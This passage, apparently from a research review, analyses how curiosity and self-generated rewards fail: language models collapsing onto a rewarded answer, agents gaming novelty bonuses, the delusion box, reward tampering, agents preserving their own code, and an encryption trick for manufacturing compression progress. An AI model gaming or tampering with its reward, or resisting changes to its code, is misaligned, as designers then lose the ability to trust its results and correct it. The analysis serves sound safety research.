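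Other fixes limit how long the model trains or which problems it trains on. Shafayat's team could stop training near peak performance by testing the model on 1% of the problems, for which they kept the correct answers. Training on only the easiest third of the problems prevented the collapse for three full passes. They could choose these problems without an answer key by picking those on which the original model's answers agreed most.

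*Co-rewarding* (2025) compares a model's answers to a question with its answers to a rephrased version. On three Qwen models, the accuracy of the votes stayed stable with this method but fell sharply with ordinary majority voting. Rephrasing makes it harder to get reward from answers that depend on wording, but a model that always answered 1 would still give matching answers to both versions. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) compares the certainty of different responses and uses only some of the feedback. It reports better performance than earlier methods of this kind.

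He and colleagues also based the reward on models' checks of their own solutions instead of on their certainty. The task was to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, which is hard to do but easy to check. After about 200 updates, the reward became less accurate as the model tried to exploit its own checking. The reward's accuracy then recovered, and true performance rose throughout.

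### Why wrong votes often do little harm

The 60% example treats one problem in isolation, but a real update combines many. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that in batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own reward accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. The rest came from other problems, because training on any problem changes parameters the model uses for all of them.

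Wrong votes therefore matter only if many of them push the parameters in the same direction, which they didn't early in training. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority was wrong on 76 problems, yet the combined update made correct answers more likely on 82% of those problems. Across five models, the average update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the update from an answer key, within the margin of error.

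Wilson and colleagues then deliberately reversed some of the rewards from the answer key and found that the number of errors mattered less than whether they had something in common. Randomly reversing up to 30% of the rewards left the direction of the update unchanged. When they instead reversed the same share by punishing the longest correct responses and rewarding the shortest wrong ones, the direction was badly off.

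This helps explain the early gains and the later collapse. At first, a model makes different mistakes on different problems, and they mostly cancel out. Once it starts giving the same answer to many problems, its errors share a direction and reinforce each other. The claim about these later errors is an inference, because the measurements of how well errors cancel cover only the first 20 updates of the run. Wilson and colleagues report that the model trained with an answer key still finished ahead.

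He et al. found that training with majority agreement for 600 updates caused collapse on sets of 512 or more problems, but not on sets of 32 or 128. In one run, they chose 32 problems where the majority was almost always wrong. The model settled on its wrong answers, but its scores on other tests still rose. Shafayat et al. offer an explanation for a similar result. On a small set, the model soon gives matching answers each time it tries a given problem. The training algorithm compares responses to the same problem, so when they all earn the same reward, it has nothing left to reinforce. A large set continues to provide problems on which the responses disagree, so training still reinforces a habit that produces agreement on every problem.

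The starting model also matters. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen models could learn general skills in mathematics and science from self-generated rewards, while Llama models tended to memorise. Before this training began, the models that learned already wrote reasoning that supported their answers. When the researchers trained a Llama model on extra mathematical text and examples of explicit reasoning, it too began to generalise.

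### Bonuses for unlikely text

Some researchers reward language models for the opposite of certainty. Amayuelas and colleagues describe two methods, CDE and CoVo, that add a curiosity bonus for responses with high perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × log π(y | x))

The exponent is the negative of the confidence reward for a response's own tokens. A response has a perplexity of 2 if its tokens have a typical probability of 0.5, and 100 if their typical probability is 0.01. CDE uses this bonus to encourage a model to try more varied responses. CoVo combines it with a reward for reasoning paths that are consistent with each other.

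The formula also has a trivial optimum. If the bonus is the logarithm of perplexity, its average at each step is the entropy of the model's next token, which is highest when all tokens are equally likely. A model that maximised only this bonus would write random text. Perplexity is high for gibberish as well as for original arguments, since both are unlikely.

Amayuelas and colleagues report no case of a model exploiting either bonus in this way. They say such methods broaden the search and help models escape poor solutions. The danger depends on whether the main reward penalises gibberish. A reward that checks only the final answer offers little protection. In Shafayat's experiment, the collapsed model surrounded the answer 1 with nonsense and still received the full reward. CoVo's consistency reward should offer more protection because it also depends on the intermediate reasoning. Designers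 could also cap the bonus or give it only for readable text, though a model might then find unlikely text that passes the filter.

### The argument that sampling is not curiosity

Amayuelas and colleagues object to calling these methods curious, writing that current agents "do not explore curiously; they explore stochastically". They argue that a language model's parameters are fixed after training, so it always turns the same text into the same probabilities. Raising the "temperature", a setting that makes less likely tokens more common, produces more varied responses, and so does generating many candidates and keeping the best, but neither changes what the model would predict about the world.

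They set four requirements for a curious agent. It must predict how its environment will respond to its actions, improve those predictions using what it observes, choose actions partly because it expects to learn from them, and keep what it learned after the original observations have left its context (the text it can currently read). An agent that works without a question from a human must also decide what to investigate.

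Their example is an agent studying a new material. An agent that explores by sampling generates many hypotheses, tests them in arbitrary order and adds the failures to its context. A curious agent uses competing hypotheses to predict the result of each possible experiment, runs the most informative one, and revises the hypotheses before choosing again. CDE and CoVo don't meet the first requirement because their bonuses measure the model's own text, and a model can generate an unusual sentence without learning anything about its environment.

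The strongest objection is that a language model can learn within its context, since its predictions often improve as it reads more observations, even though its parameters stay fixed. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this can meet the first two requirements. They reply that the improvement doesn't guide the choice of the next action and disappears when the observations leave the context. The first point is stronger, because an agent with a long enough context could finish an entire investigation before losing anything. They also propose a test in which an agent chooses between two actions of similar value for the task. A curious agent should prefer the more informative one, and this preference should disappear when researchers remove the intrinsic reward.

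Some language-model systems already come close to meeting the requirements. WorldLLM, for example, keeps a list of written hypotheses about its environment and chooses actions using an intrinsic reward. According to Amayuelas and colleagues, rewarding prediction error worked best, while rewarding learning progress did worse because progress was hard to estimate.

The requirements distinguish curiosity from random variation, but an agent with a bad curiosity reward could meet them and still fail in the ways seen in games. The definition allows agents to use prediction error as a sign of where they might learn, so an agent that keeps changing the channels on a noisy television could still qualify.

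### Where the comparison with game-playing agents holds

In both settings, the reward matches the intended goal only under certain conditions. Curiosity led to high scores in Atari games partly because game designers reward progress with new things to see. Rewarding a language model for agreeing with its own majority answer improves it when its most common answers tend to be correct. But the agent or model can learn an easier way to earn the reward, and performance may then fall while the reward rises.

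The main difference is that a novelty bonus falls as an agent repeats itself, while a confidence reward rises. So a loop built on novelty needs something to keep the bonus from fading, such as randomness, forgetting or a sound that the discriminator can't match, but one built on confidence needs nothing from the environment. Confidence rewards are therefore more like the rewards for low surprise behind the dark-room problem than like curiosity.

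The fixes for curiosity agents don't transfer easily to language models either. Rewarding learning progress depends on checking a model's predictions against what happened next. A language model that votes on its own answers has no outcome to check them against, so it could become steadily more certain of a wrong answer and be rewarded for this as if it were progress.

A language model answering a list of mathematics problems also can't choose which problem comes next, so it can't seek out a source of reward as the agent in Alien did. It can only get more reward by changing its responses. A language model working as an agent that searches the web or runs programs doesn't have this restriction, because its actions determine what it observes.

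## Would a much more capable curious agent manipulate its own senses?

An agent's actions can change its senses as well as what it observes. A robot can reach its own camera, for example, though a game-playing agent can't reach the program that records its screen. Dean and colleagues warn in *See, Hear, Explore* that a robot with their reward "might learn to damage sensors to create novel associations", but they did not test this prediction. Theorists have a good argument that one kind of curiosity would leave the senses alone in an agent with unlimited computing power, but the argument is weaker for agents that anyone could build.

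### Three targets

A curious agent can raise its reward by exploiting the world, as the agent in Alien did when it kept crossing the screen. The picture, the sound and the discriminator all worked as intended. An agent can also alter its sensors, for example by pulling a microphone cable loose, so that an unchanged reward program receives different data. Or it can alter the reward computation, by changing the discriminator or overwriting the number it returns. Researchers call altering the computation reward tampering.

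Whether an agent gains reward by damaging its sensors depends on the kind of damage. In the idealised calculation for Dean's discriminator, an agent with a dead microphone soon earns nothing, because every false pair then has zero weight. If the microphone instead crackles at random, regardless of what the camera shows, and all the crackles are equally distinct, the agent earns about 0.69 per step indefinitely. For an agent with a novelty bonus, a scratched lens would make familiar rooms look new until its network learned what they look like through the scratch, and the agent would then need another scratch to make them look new again.

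A robot could learn to manipulate its own senses without planning to. If it knocked its microphone by accident and the reward rose, the learning algorithm would reinforce the knock. A more capable agent could predict the increase in reward and damage the microphone deliberately.

### A box that rewrites observations

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), study this temptation with an imaginary device, the delusion box. It sits between the agent and the rest of the world, which they call the inner environment. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and also a program d for the box. If the inner environment produces the observation oᵉ, the agent receives

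o = d(oᵉ)

At first the box passes everything through unchanged. The agent can reprogram it to show anything at all.

The agents are idealised. Each one considers every computer program that could be generating its observations, gives each program a prior probability, and drops those that its experience contradicts. It then chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The four agents differ in what they value and how they weight the future:

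| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward number contained in each observation | Sets the number to 1, the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that satisfy a fixed goal, the sooner the better | Displays those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Each observation that it predicts correctly | Displays a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible worlds as it can | Does not rely on the box |

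The reward-seeker has to be fairly sure that the box exists before using it. If its honest rewards average 0.5, it will start using the box by the time it thinks the box is two-thirds likely to exist. The goal-seeker will use the box at a much lower probability, because each step of delay halves the value of success. If the real goal takes 10 steps and the box can fake it in 3, any probability above 1 in 128 is enough. The prediction-seeker uses the box to give itself unchanging observations, which are easy to predict.

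Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeker's behaviour to drug use, except that this agent can still see the world because it has to falsify only its reward. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker replace everything they observe, so they can no longer see the world.

### Why the knowledge-seeker leaves the box alone

The knowledge-seeker's utility is

u(h) = −ρ(h)

where h is everything the agent has done and observed, and ρ(h) is the total prior probability of the worlds that are still consistent with it. The agent counts this utility only at a fixed time in the future, so it gains nothing from learning quickly and then stopping.

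As an example with invented numbers, suppose the agent starts out considering 16 worlds equally likely. Eight of them contain a box, and those 8 differ in three yes-or-no facts about the inner environment. If the agent programs the box to show a test pattern and sees it appear, the agent can rule out the 8 worlds without a box, which lowers ρ(h) to 1/2. Showing another pattern would rule out nothing more, because all the remaining worlds predict it equally well. Observing the three facts leaves a single world and lowers ρ(h) to 1/16. The agent therefore does better by observing the inner environment than by using the box to show itself patterns.

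Ring and Orseau present this as an argument, not a proof. It strictly applies only to an agent that already knows the true environment when it plans, though they expect a learning agent to come to behave the same way. They conclude only that the agent won't use the box consistently, so the agent might still use it occasionally.

*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes another solution to the delusion box, which is to compute utility from the agent's model of the world instead of from its observations. The agent then gains nothing from a fake picture if it knows the picture is fake. This requires an accurate model, although the paper points out that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. The solution is hard to apply to curiosity, because a curious agent's model is inaccurate wherever it still has something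 to learn.

### When the agent can change its own code

In a second set-up, the environment can read and overwrite the agent's code, and the agent can choose its own next version. Ring and Orseau argue that, in a simplified case, the reward-seeker behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its code, because the box provides full reward as long as the code survives. The prediction-seeker needs information about its surroundings to stay safe, but looking at them leads to prediction errors. The knowledge-seeker also protects itself, but does so to keep investigating. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. However, their argument concerns self-deception, and nothing in the utility function discourages the agent from harming people or things while it investigates.

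These agents judge each change to their code by their present utility function. A knowledge-seeker would gain nothing by rewriting itself to value test patterns, because the rewritten agent would learn less by its present standard. The learning algorithm of the curiosity agents in the game experiments, by contrast, reinforces whatever raised the reward program's output. If such an agent could overwrite that output, training would reinforce the overwriting.

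### Knowledge-seeking in a random world

The 2011 agent has a weakness that the delusion box does not expose. All its possible worlds are deterministic, so it treats the result of every coin toss as information about which world it is in. Each toss halves ρ(h), and ten tosses divide it by 1,024, although the agent has learned nothing that helps it predict the next one. It might therefore avoid the delusion box but still prefer listening to static from a microphone. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes how noise similarly distracts a closely related agent, which maximises entropy, from telling possible environments apart.

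Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, fix this by allowing hypotheses that contain randomness and rewarding information gain. In *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, the expected gain from an action is

Σ w(ν) × KL(ν ‖ ξ)

Here w(ν) is the agent's current belief in hypothesis ν, and ξ is the average of all the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by belief. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the predictions of ν are from that average.

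Suppose an agent has two buttons, each of which plays a high or a low tone. It has two equally likely hypotheses, one in which the left button plays the high tone 90% of the time and one in which it does so 10% of the time. Both hypotheses give the right button a 50% chance of either tone. Averaged over the hypotheses, each button has an even chance of playing the high tone, so each press has an entropy of 1 bit and an entropy-seeker is indifferent between them. The expected information gain is 0.53 bits for the left button and 0 for the right. Noise, such as the right button's tones or the crackling microphone, doesn't attract an agent that seeks information gain, because every hypothesis predicts it equally well and hearing it doesn't change the agent's beliefs.

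Orseau and colleagues also show that their agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, and that it avoids traps it could not escape. The second result is a reason to expect that the agent would protect its sensors, since a robot that destroys its only camera can no longer learn anything by seeing.

### What the proofs assume

Both papers describe agents with unlimited computing power. Ring and Orseau allow theirs to be incomputable, because only an incomputable agent is guaranteed to find the best strategy. The 2013 agent also needs the true environment to be among its hypotheses. A real robot satisfies neither condition. It can't work out all the consequences of what it knows, and its model is usually a neural network that can only approximate the world.

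If none of the agent's hypotheses is true, noise can become attractive again. Suppose a microphone crackles high or low with equal probability, but the agent considers only two possibilities: that 80% of crackles are high, or that 80% are low. A run of high crackles convinces it of the first, and a longer run of low crackles can later convince it of the second. These reversals become rarer over time but never stop. An agent rewarded for changes in belief gets a reward for each one, even though it never gets closer to the truth.

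An ideal agent cannot use the delusion box to surprise itself, because it knows what every program will output. But a robot with an ordinary processor could surprise itself by programming the box to show the results of a calculation too long for it to predict. Ring and Orseau's argument does not cover this robot, and a similar trick is central to a dispute over another reward for learning.

### Compression progress

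Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, proposes that an agent should store everything it observes, keep looking for shorter ways to encode the record, and earn a reward for each bit it saves. In the notation of a later paper, the reward is

i = C(pₜ, hₜ₊₁) − C(pₜ₊₁, hₜ₊₁)

where hₜ₊₁ is the record so far, pₜ and pₜ₊₁ are the old and the improved compressor, and C is the number of bits that each needs to encode the record. Schmidhuber's example of a large saving is the law of gravity, a short rule that shortens the description of every falling apple ever observed. Darkness and white noise both earn nothing.

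He extends the idea to art, music and jokes, which he thinks please people by revealing a regularity they had missed. But the paper treats curiosity mainly as an aid to solving other problems. It assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help, and explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity does harm.

Yudkowsky writes in *Unforeseen maximum* that Schmidhuber proposed compression progress as the best and most moral goal for an AI at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI. The New Atlantis (2009), which covered the talk live, reports his theory of art and science but does not mention this proposal. The difference between explaining art and science and choosing an AI's goal matters because Yudkowsky's objection is most serious for an agent that has no goal besides compression progress.

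### Manufacturing progress

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI safety, replied from the audience that the reward would favour something very different from art and science. With numbers added for illustration, the trick works like this:

1. The agent builds a machine that picks a random 256-bit key, hides it, and uses it to encrypt a string of one million 1s.
2. The machine shows the agent the encrypted string. It looks like noise, so the compressor needs a million bits to store it.
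3. The machine reveals the key. The compressor can now replace the string with an instruction to encrypt a million 1s with that key, which takes 256 bits and a short program that it has to store only once.
4. The agent earns a reward of almost a million bits, and the machine picks a new key.

Experience doesn't end this loop. Even if the agent knows that every string consists of encrypted 1s, it can't compress the next one until it has the next key. The machine is also close to the best possible source of reward. An agent can't save more bits on a piece of data than it first needed to store it, and with this machine it saves more than 99.9% of them. Schmidhuber estimates that a human brain could store a lifetime of sensory input at about 100,000 bits per second. An agent with that capacity could earn nearly 100,000 bits of reward every second while learning only keys that are useless outside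 the machine.

Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, puts the objection more strongly, writing that such an agent is much more likely to build these machines than to pursue anything like human creativity. The reward formula clearly favours building the machine, though a weak agent could not build it or foresee the reward, and none of this rests on an experiment. Yudkowsky argues that people who propose a goal miss this because they compare the options they find attractive, notice that the best of these scores highest, and never think of the strange option that scores higher.

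The formula is flawed because it compares two compressors on the same record, so it rewards the agent when the record shrinks but does not penalize it when an encrypted string makes the record longer. The bicycle-riding agent from 1998 went in circles for the same reason. Penalizing growth would turn each round of the machine into a loss of about 256 bits. But it would also penalize most other new observations, so the agent would do best by staying in a dark room.

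### A partial reply

Yudkowsky's accounts do not include an answer from Schmidhuber. Looks gives the most detailed reply in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (2010), and thanks Schmidhuber there for discussing the subject. Looks credits Steve Rayhawk with a similar objection, in which a short hidden seed generates a long sequence of seemingly random bits and the agent then gets the seed.

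The reply depends on how the agent measures the complexity of a description. If only program length counts, and not running time, then after seeing the first few hundred bits of the sequence the agent can already use a short program that tries every possible seed until one reproduces those bits, and then generates the rest. Receiving the seed later therefore does not shorten the description. If the measure also includes running time, but grows only logarithmically with it, the seed still saves little. In the encryption example it would save about 240 bits instead of almost a million.

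As Looks acknowledges, this doesn't protect the agents Schmidhuber designed the principle for. They have limited computing power, and trying every 256-bit key would take about 10⁷⁷ attempts. Looks suggests weighting the reward by the importance of the data, so that an agent is rewarded for compressing books or faces but not machine-made noise. This would rule out the original trick, but somebody would have to decide which data is important. Yudkowsky expects an agent to respond to such patches by switching to the nearest alternative they still allow. For example, it might produce endless books from a hidden formula and then reveal the formula.

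Schmidhuber's more recent work does not remove the incentive either. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) ask how an agent can tell in advance where progress will come from. They prove that the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one. An agent that relied on this rule would soon give up on an encrypted string it found by chance, but if it had built the machine itself, it would know that the key was coming. The paper also describes observations as most interesting when they allow a shorter description of older data, as a revealed key does.

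### Learning progress and information gain

Herrmann and Schmidhuber treat compression progress, learning progress and information gain as overlapping measures, none of which fully covers the others. The objection affects each measure differently.

An agent rewarded for learning progress could exploit its reward without encryption if it had something it could scramble and relearn. Suppose four buttons play four tones, and a switch reassigns the tones at random. After each use of the switch, the model's error jumps and then falls as the agent relearns the buttons. If only the falls counted toward the reward, the agent could collect reward this way forever. *Curiosity-Critic* sets negative rewards to zero in its experiments, so it may be vulnerable to this loop. In Learning Progress Monitoring, the jump produces a negative reward that should roughly cancel the later gains.

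The trick would not work well on an ideal agent rewarded for information gain. With unlimited computing power and knowledge of how the machine worked, the agent could identify the key from roughly the first 256 bits of the encrypted string, so it would learn nothing when the key was revealed. It could gain at most 256 bits from each new key, and none if it regarded the choice of key as noise. A robot with limited computing power is still vulnerable because its beliefs about the string do change when the key appears. Rewarding changes in belief would therefore give it a reason to run the machine, either in the world or as a program inside the delusion box.

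## Are these failures reward hacking?

Some of these failures are reward hacking. An agent in a reward loop raises its reward in a way that undermines what its designer wanted, which is what most researchers mean by the term. A reward that vanishes or goes flat is a different kind of failure, because it leaves the agent nothing to exploit. A few cases are hard to classify because the answer depends on what the designer wanted from exploration, which designers of curiosity rewards rarely state exactly.

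### What the terms mean

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses "reward hacking" to mean an easy solution that formally maximises the objective but goes against the designer's intent. In its example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no messes closes its eyes. One cause it lists is a reward that comes from a learned model, which may give very high values to some unusual inputs. Most curiosity rewards come from such a model.

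*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term in its title as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". One of its examples is an agent that OpenAI researchers trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game where players earn points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers rewarded the agent for its score and expected it to finish the race. As Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI Finds A Way*, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average the agent scored 20% more than human players.

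Reward tampering is narrower than reward hacking. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines it as an agent inappropriately influencing the process that produces its reward. The agent might rewrite the reward function or falsify the function's input, as an agent with a delusion box does. The definition excludes gaming, where the agent leaves the process alone and finds a behaviour that the process rewards too highly. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) treats gaming and tampering as the two forms of reward hacking.

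Recent papers draw fewer distinctions. Dharna, Krakovna and colleagues use "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" interchangeably. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (November 2026), a paper on language models, defines reward hacking as any behaviour that increases the proxy reward while decreasing the true reward.

### A formal test

That definition resembles a formal one from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Let J₁(π) be the return that a policy π can expect under the true reward, and J₂(π) its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

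J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π′ to π then raises the proxy return and lowers the true one.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each cleaned room is worth 1 to the robot's owner. Suppose the proxy rewards only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone earns a proxy reward and a true reward of 1 each, while cleaning the other two rooms earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. The proxy reward is higher for the worse policy, so the proxy is hackable. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot's policy is a fixed list of rooms.

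This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic with 90% probability and does nothing else earns 0.9 on both measures. A robot that always cleans the kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1, so the proxy again favours the worse policy.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when every policy is available, including stochastic ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. Almost every useful proxy is therefore hackable, so we learn little by showing that a curiosity reward is hackable. They also point out that an agent may never find the policies that exploit a hackable reward. It is more useful to ask whether training led the agent to a policy that earns more of the proxy reward and less of the true one.

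A reward that stays at zero or any other fixed value whatever the agent does is unhackable because it doesn't influence the agent. Vanished and flat rewards approximate this case. In Q*bert and Space Invaders the reward was only roughly constant, so small differences could make it hackable in the strict sense, but Dean and colleagues report no agent exploiting those differences.

### Applying the test

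Applying the test requires specifying the true reward. Dean and colleagues write that an exploration policy should uncover states that lead to a better understanding of the world. In the table, the true reward is therefore coverage or learning for the curious agents, and the obvious goal of the task for the other two.

| Case | Proxy | Does the agent gain proxy reward at the expense of the aim? | Classification |
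|---|---|---|---|
| Alien: crossing the screen | Association reward | Yes | Reward hacking |
| Q*bert: familiar hops | Association reward | No, the reward is close to zero | Vanished reward |
| Space Invaders: background beat | Association reward | No, all behaviour earns about the same | Flat reward |
| Television: changing channels | Prediction-error reward | Yes | Reward hacking |
| Montezuma's Revenge: jumping over skulls | Novelty bonus | Partly, and the gain shrinks with repetition | Borderline |
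| NetHack: hallucinated oracle | Task reward | Yes | Reward hacking, arguably tampering |
| CoastRunners: circling in the lagoon | Game score | Yes | Reward hacking |

The agent's behavior around the skulls is a borderline case of reward hacking. The agent did find rare states, which the bonus was meant to reward, but it neglected the search for new rooms.

The hallucinated oracle is the only curiosity-related case in the table that looks like tampering. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent tampers with the input of its reward function if it changes how observations relate to task-relevant facts beyond what the designers intended. The NetHack agent falsified the input of its task reward by hallucinating an oracle, whereas the agents in Alien and at the television gamed their curiosity rewards.

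The agent's behavior in Alien could count as tampering under one reading. The agent's experience trains the discriminator, so everything the agent does affects its future reward function. Everitt and colleagues call this tampering only if it breaks a condition that the designers relied on, such as nobody interfering with the training data. Dean's team intended the agent's experience to train the discriminator. If they had also relied on that experience being varied, constant crossing would have broken that condition. Without such an assumption, gaming is the better description.

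Dharna and colleagues classify a similar curiosity failure as reward hacking. The developer Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red and rewarded it whenever the screen differed enough from every stored screen. The agent soon left its starting room but stayed in a part of the first town where moving water, flowers and characters kept combining into new screens. Ten objects with four animation frames each can produce about a million different pictures. Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

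*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a different definition, which applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under some base policy, such as ordinary human driving. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one from Skalse's team.

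The clearest candidate under this definition is the prediction-error agent that Savinov and colleagues trained without a task reward. It covered less ground than an agent that had no reward to learn from, but the researchers didn't measure whether prediction error and coverage were correlated to begin with. The definition is hard to apply to Alien because Dean's team compared their agent with other curious agents, not with random play.

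### Was the bonus ever the goal?

Critics of the label can reply that designers add a curiosity bonus to encourage exploration, not to define the whole goal, and judge the agent by something else. On this view, the researchers who trained the boat chose the wrong objective, while an agent stuck in front of a television is only exploring badly.

Krakovna and colleagues describe the boat's points for hitting targets as a shaping reward, which is an aid to learning, like a curiosity bonus. They count such auxiliary rewards as part of the specification, along with the training environment. By their definition, then, an agent can game a bonus that nobody intended as the final goal.

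The objection is more convincing when no policy maximises the bonus. Skalse and colleagues recommend treating learned rewards as aids to policy learning and validating the resulting policy before deployment. Mhammedi and Cohan go further and use their novelty signal only to guide a search. If random images misled that search, "poor exploration" would describe the problem well. It describes Savinov's agent less well, because that agent's coverage fell as it got better at earning its reward, and more skill would normally help an agent that is simply bad at exploring.

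Savinov's team asked whether an agent that keeps switching channels is curious, and answered, "Maybe, but it is unproductive" for reaching a goal. If curiosity means only seeking surprise, the agent is doing what its designers specified. It is gaming the specification only if they also wanted something else. Either aim in the table would count as something else, since an agent that keeps changing the channel covers no new ground and learns nothing more about a random sequence of pictures.

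Researchers usually measure exploration by game score, which is itself a proxy. The test from Skalse's team is symmetric, so a conflict between score and curiosity reward does not show which one is flawed. Dean and colleagues note that in Q*bert, the states that bring a high score may not matter much for exploration.

Agents can also hack a score. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 NetHack competition stayed on the early levels and kept killing monsters instead of progressing towards the end of the game. The low score in Alien is therefore weaker evidence of hacking than the repeated crossing itself. Savinov's count of visited squares measures exploration more directly, but it requires map coordinates that many environments don't provide.

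### When the reward changes during training

The proofs by Skalse and colleagues cover rewards that depend only on the current state and action. A curiosity reward also depends on what the agent's model has already learned. The aim can also depend on history. If the aim is coverage, for example, a second visit to a square adds nothing.

The reward becomes a fixed function again if the state includes the model's parameters and the list of visited squares, though this state is much larger. Everitt and colleagues do something similar when they write the reward as R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state and Θₜ is the changeable parameters of the reward function. The theorem that nearly all proxies are hackable still doesn't apply directly, because it covers sets of policies that can respond freely to every part of the state, and a game-playing agent can't see its discriminator's parameters.

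In practice, it is simpler to ask which version of the model should score the policies. One option is to freeze the model at some point in training. Another, which isn't from these papers, is to train a separate model on each policy's experience until the model stops improving, and then compare the policies' rewards.

The idealised calculation for Alien, with a beep that is independent of the picture, shows the difference. Suppose that an agent touring the maze hears the beep on 1% of steps and an agent that keeps crossing the screen hears it on 25%. These are the average rewards per step:

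| Discriminator trained on | Touring the maze | Crossing the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Touring | 0.44 | 1.29 |
| Crossing | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| The policy's own experience | 0.44 | 0.66 |

Crossing earns more in every row, so the classification of Alien doesn't depend on which discriminator scores it.

Whether jumping over the skulls counts as reward hacking depends on whether the visit counts are frozen or keep growing. If they are frozen late in training, jumping over a skull could earn ten times as much as standing in a familiar corridor. If they grow indefinitely, the average bonus approaches zero for both. For a training run of fixed length, a designer should probably still count the jumps as a problem, because the run may end long before the bonus fades.

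A frozen model can also be misleading because it gives the same bonus for a new room however often the agent returns, so the room looks like an endless source of reward. This is a problem for one defence against tampering that Everitt and colleagues analyse and trace to Schmidhuber, in which the agent evaluates its plans with its current reward function and so expects no benefit from changing that function later.

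The same rule makes a curious agent ignore that its bonus shrinks with repeated visits. Under a bonus of 1/√n, a place the agent has visited four times currently gives 0.5. The agent would value ten more visits at 5, but it would actually receive a total of about 3.4. The defence therefore removes a reason to tamper but makes repetition look more attractive. Everitt and colleagues leave the incentives created by intrinsic objectives to future work.

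### Goodhart's law, with and without a changing reward

Under Goodhart's law, from economics, a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot whose bleach use reflects how much it cleans. If the designer rewards the robot for using bleach, it may pour bleach down the drain. In CoastRunners, hitting targets goes together with progress when the player is trying to finish, but not when an agent maximises points.

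The television and the sound in Alien work the same way. When an agent wanders around, a surprising observation is often a sign of a new place. Once the agent learns to cause surprises on demand, they are no longer evidence of where it has been.

Amodei and colleagues treat feedback loops as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which part of the objective reinforces itself. For example, a program may show popular advertisements in larger type, which makes them more popular still. Language models rewarded for agreeing with their own majority answer fit this description, because every round of training makes the majority larger. The loop in Alien does not fit it, because in the idealised calculation the reward for a beep falls as beeps become more common, yet the loop persists.

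Goodhart's law doesn't explain the failures in Q*bert and Space Invaders, because neither required the agent to optimize the measure. The reward in Q*bert ran out, and the beat in Space Invaders carried little information about exploration from the start.

Krakovna and colleagues warn that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate, unintended solution that a poorer one would miss. This applies directly to the boat, since its reward never changes and a better learner will only find the lagoon sooner. A curiosity agent contains two learners, the policy and the model behind the reward, and improving them has different effects:

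| Failure | Better policy learning | Better reward model |
|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners | Finds the loop sooner | Not applicable, since the score is fixed |
| Alien | Finds the loop sooner | May end the loop |
| Television | Finds the loop sooner | Doesn't help, since the pictures are random |
| Q*bert | Has no reward to follow | Uses up the reward sooner |
| Space Invaders | Has no difference in reward to follow | May learn the rhythm, so that the reward vanishes |

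The entries for Alien and Space Invaders are inferences from how the discriminator works. Dean's team gave it a stack of four frames and a sound clip of about a fifteenth of a second. When a delayed sound arrives, the frames may no longer show the crossing that caused it. A discriminator with a longer memory might learn to match the sound to the crossing, and crossing would stop earning reward. The agent would then be in the same position as the Q*bert agent.

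### How to tell the failures apart

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tests agents with a performance function that they can't see. The agent learns from its reward, while the researchers use the hidden function to check whether it behaves as intended. For the boat, the hidden measure could be how often it finishes the race. Skalse and colleagues describe how, typically in such cases, the proxy and the true reward both rise at first, then the true reward suddenly collapses while the proxy keeps rising.

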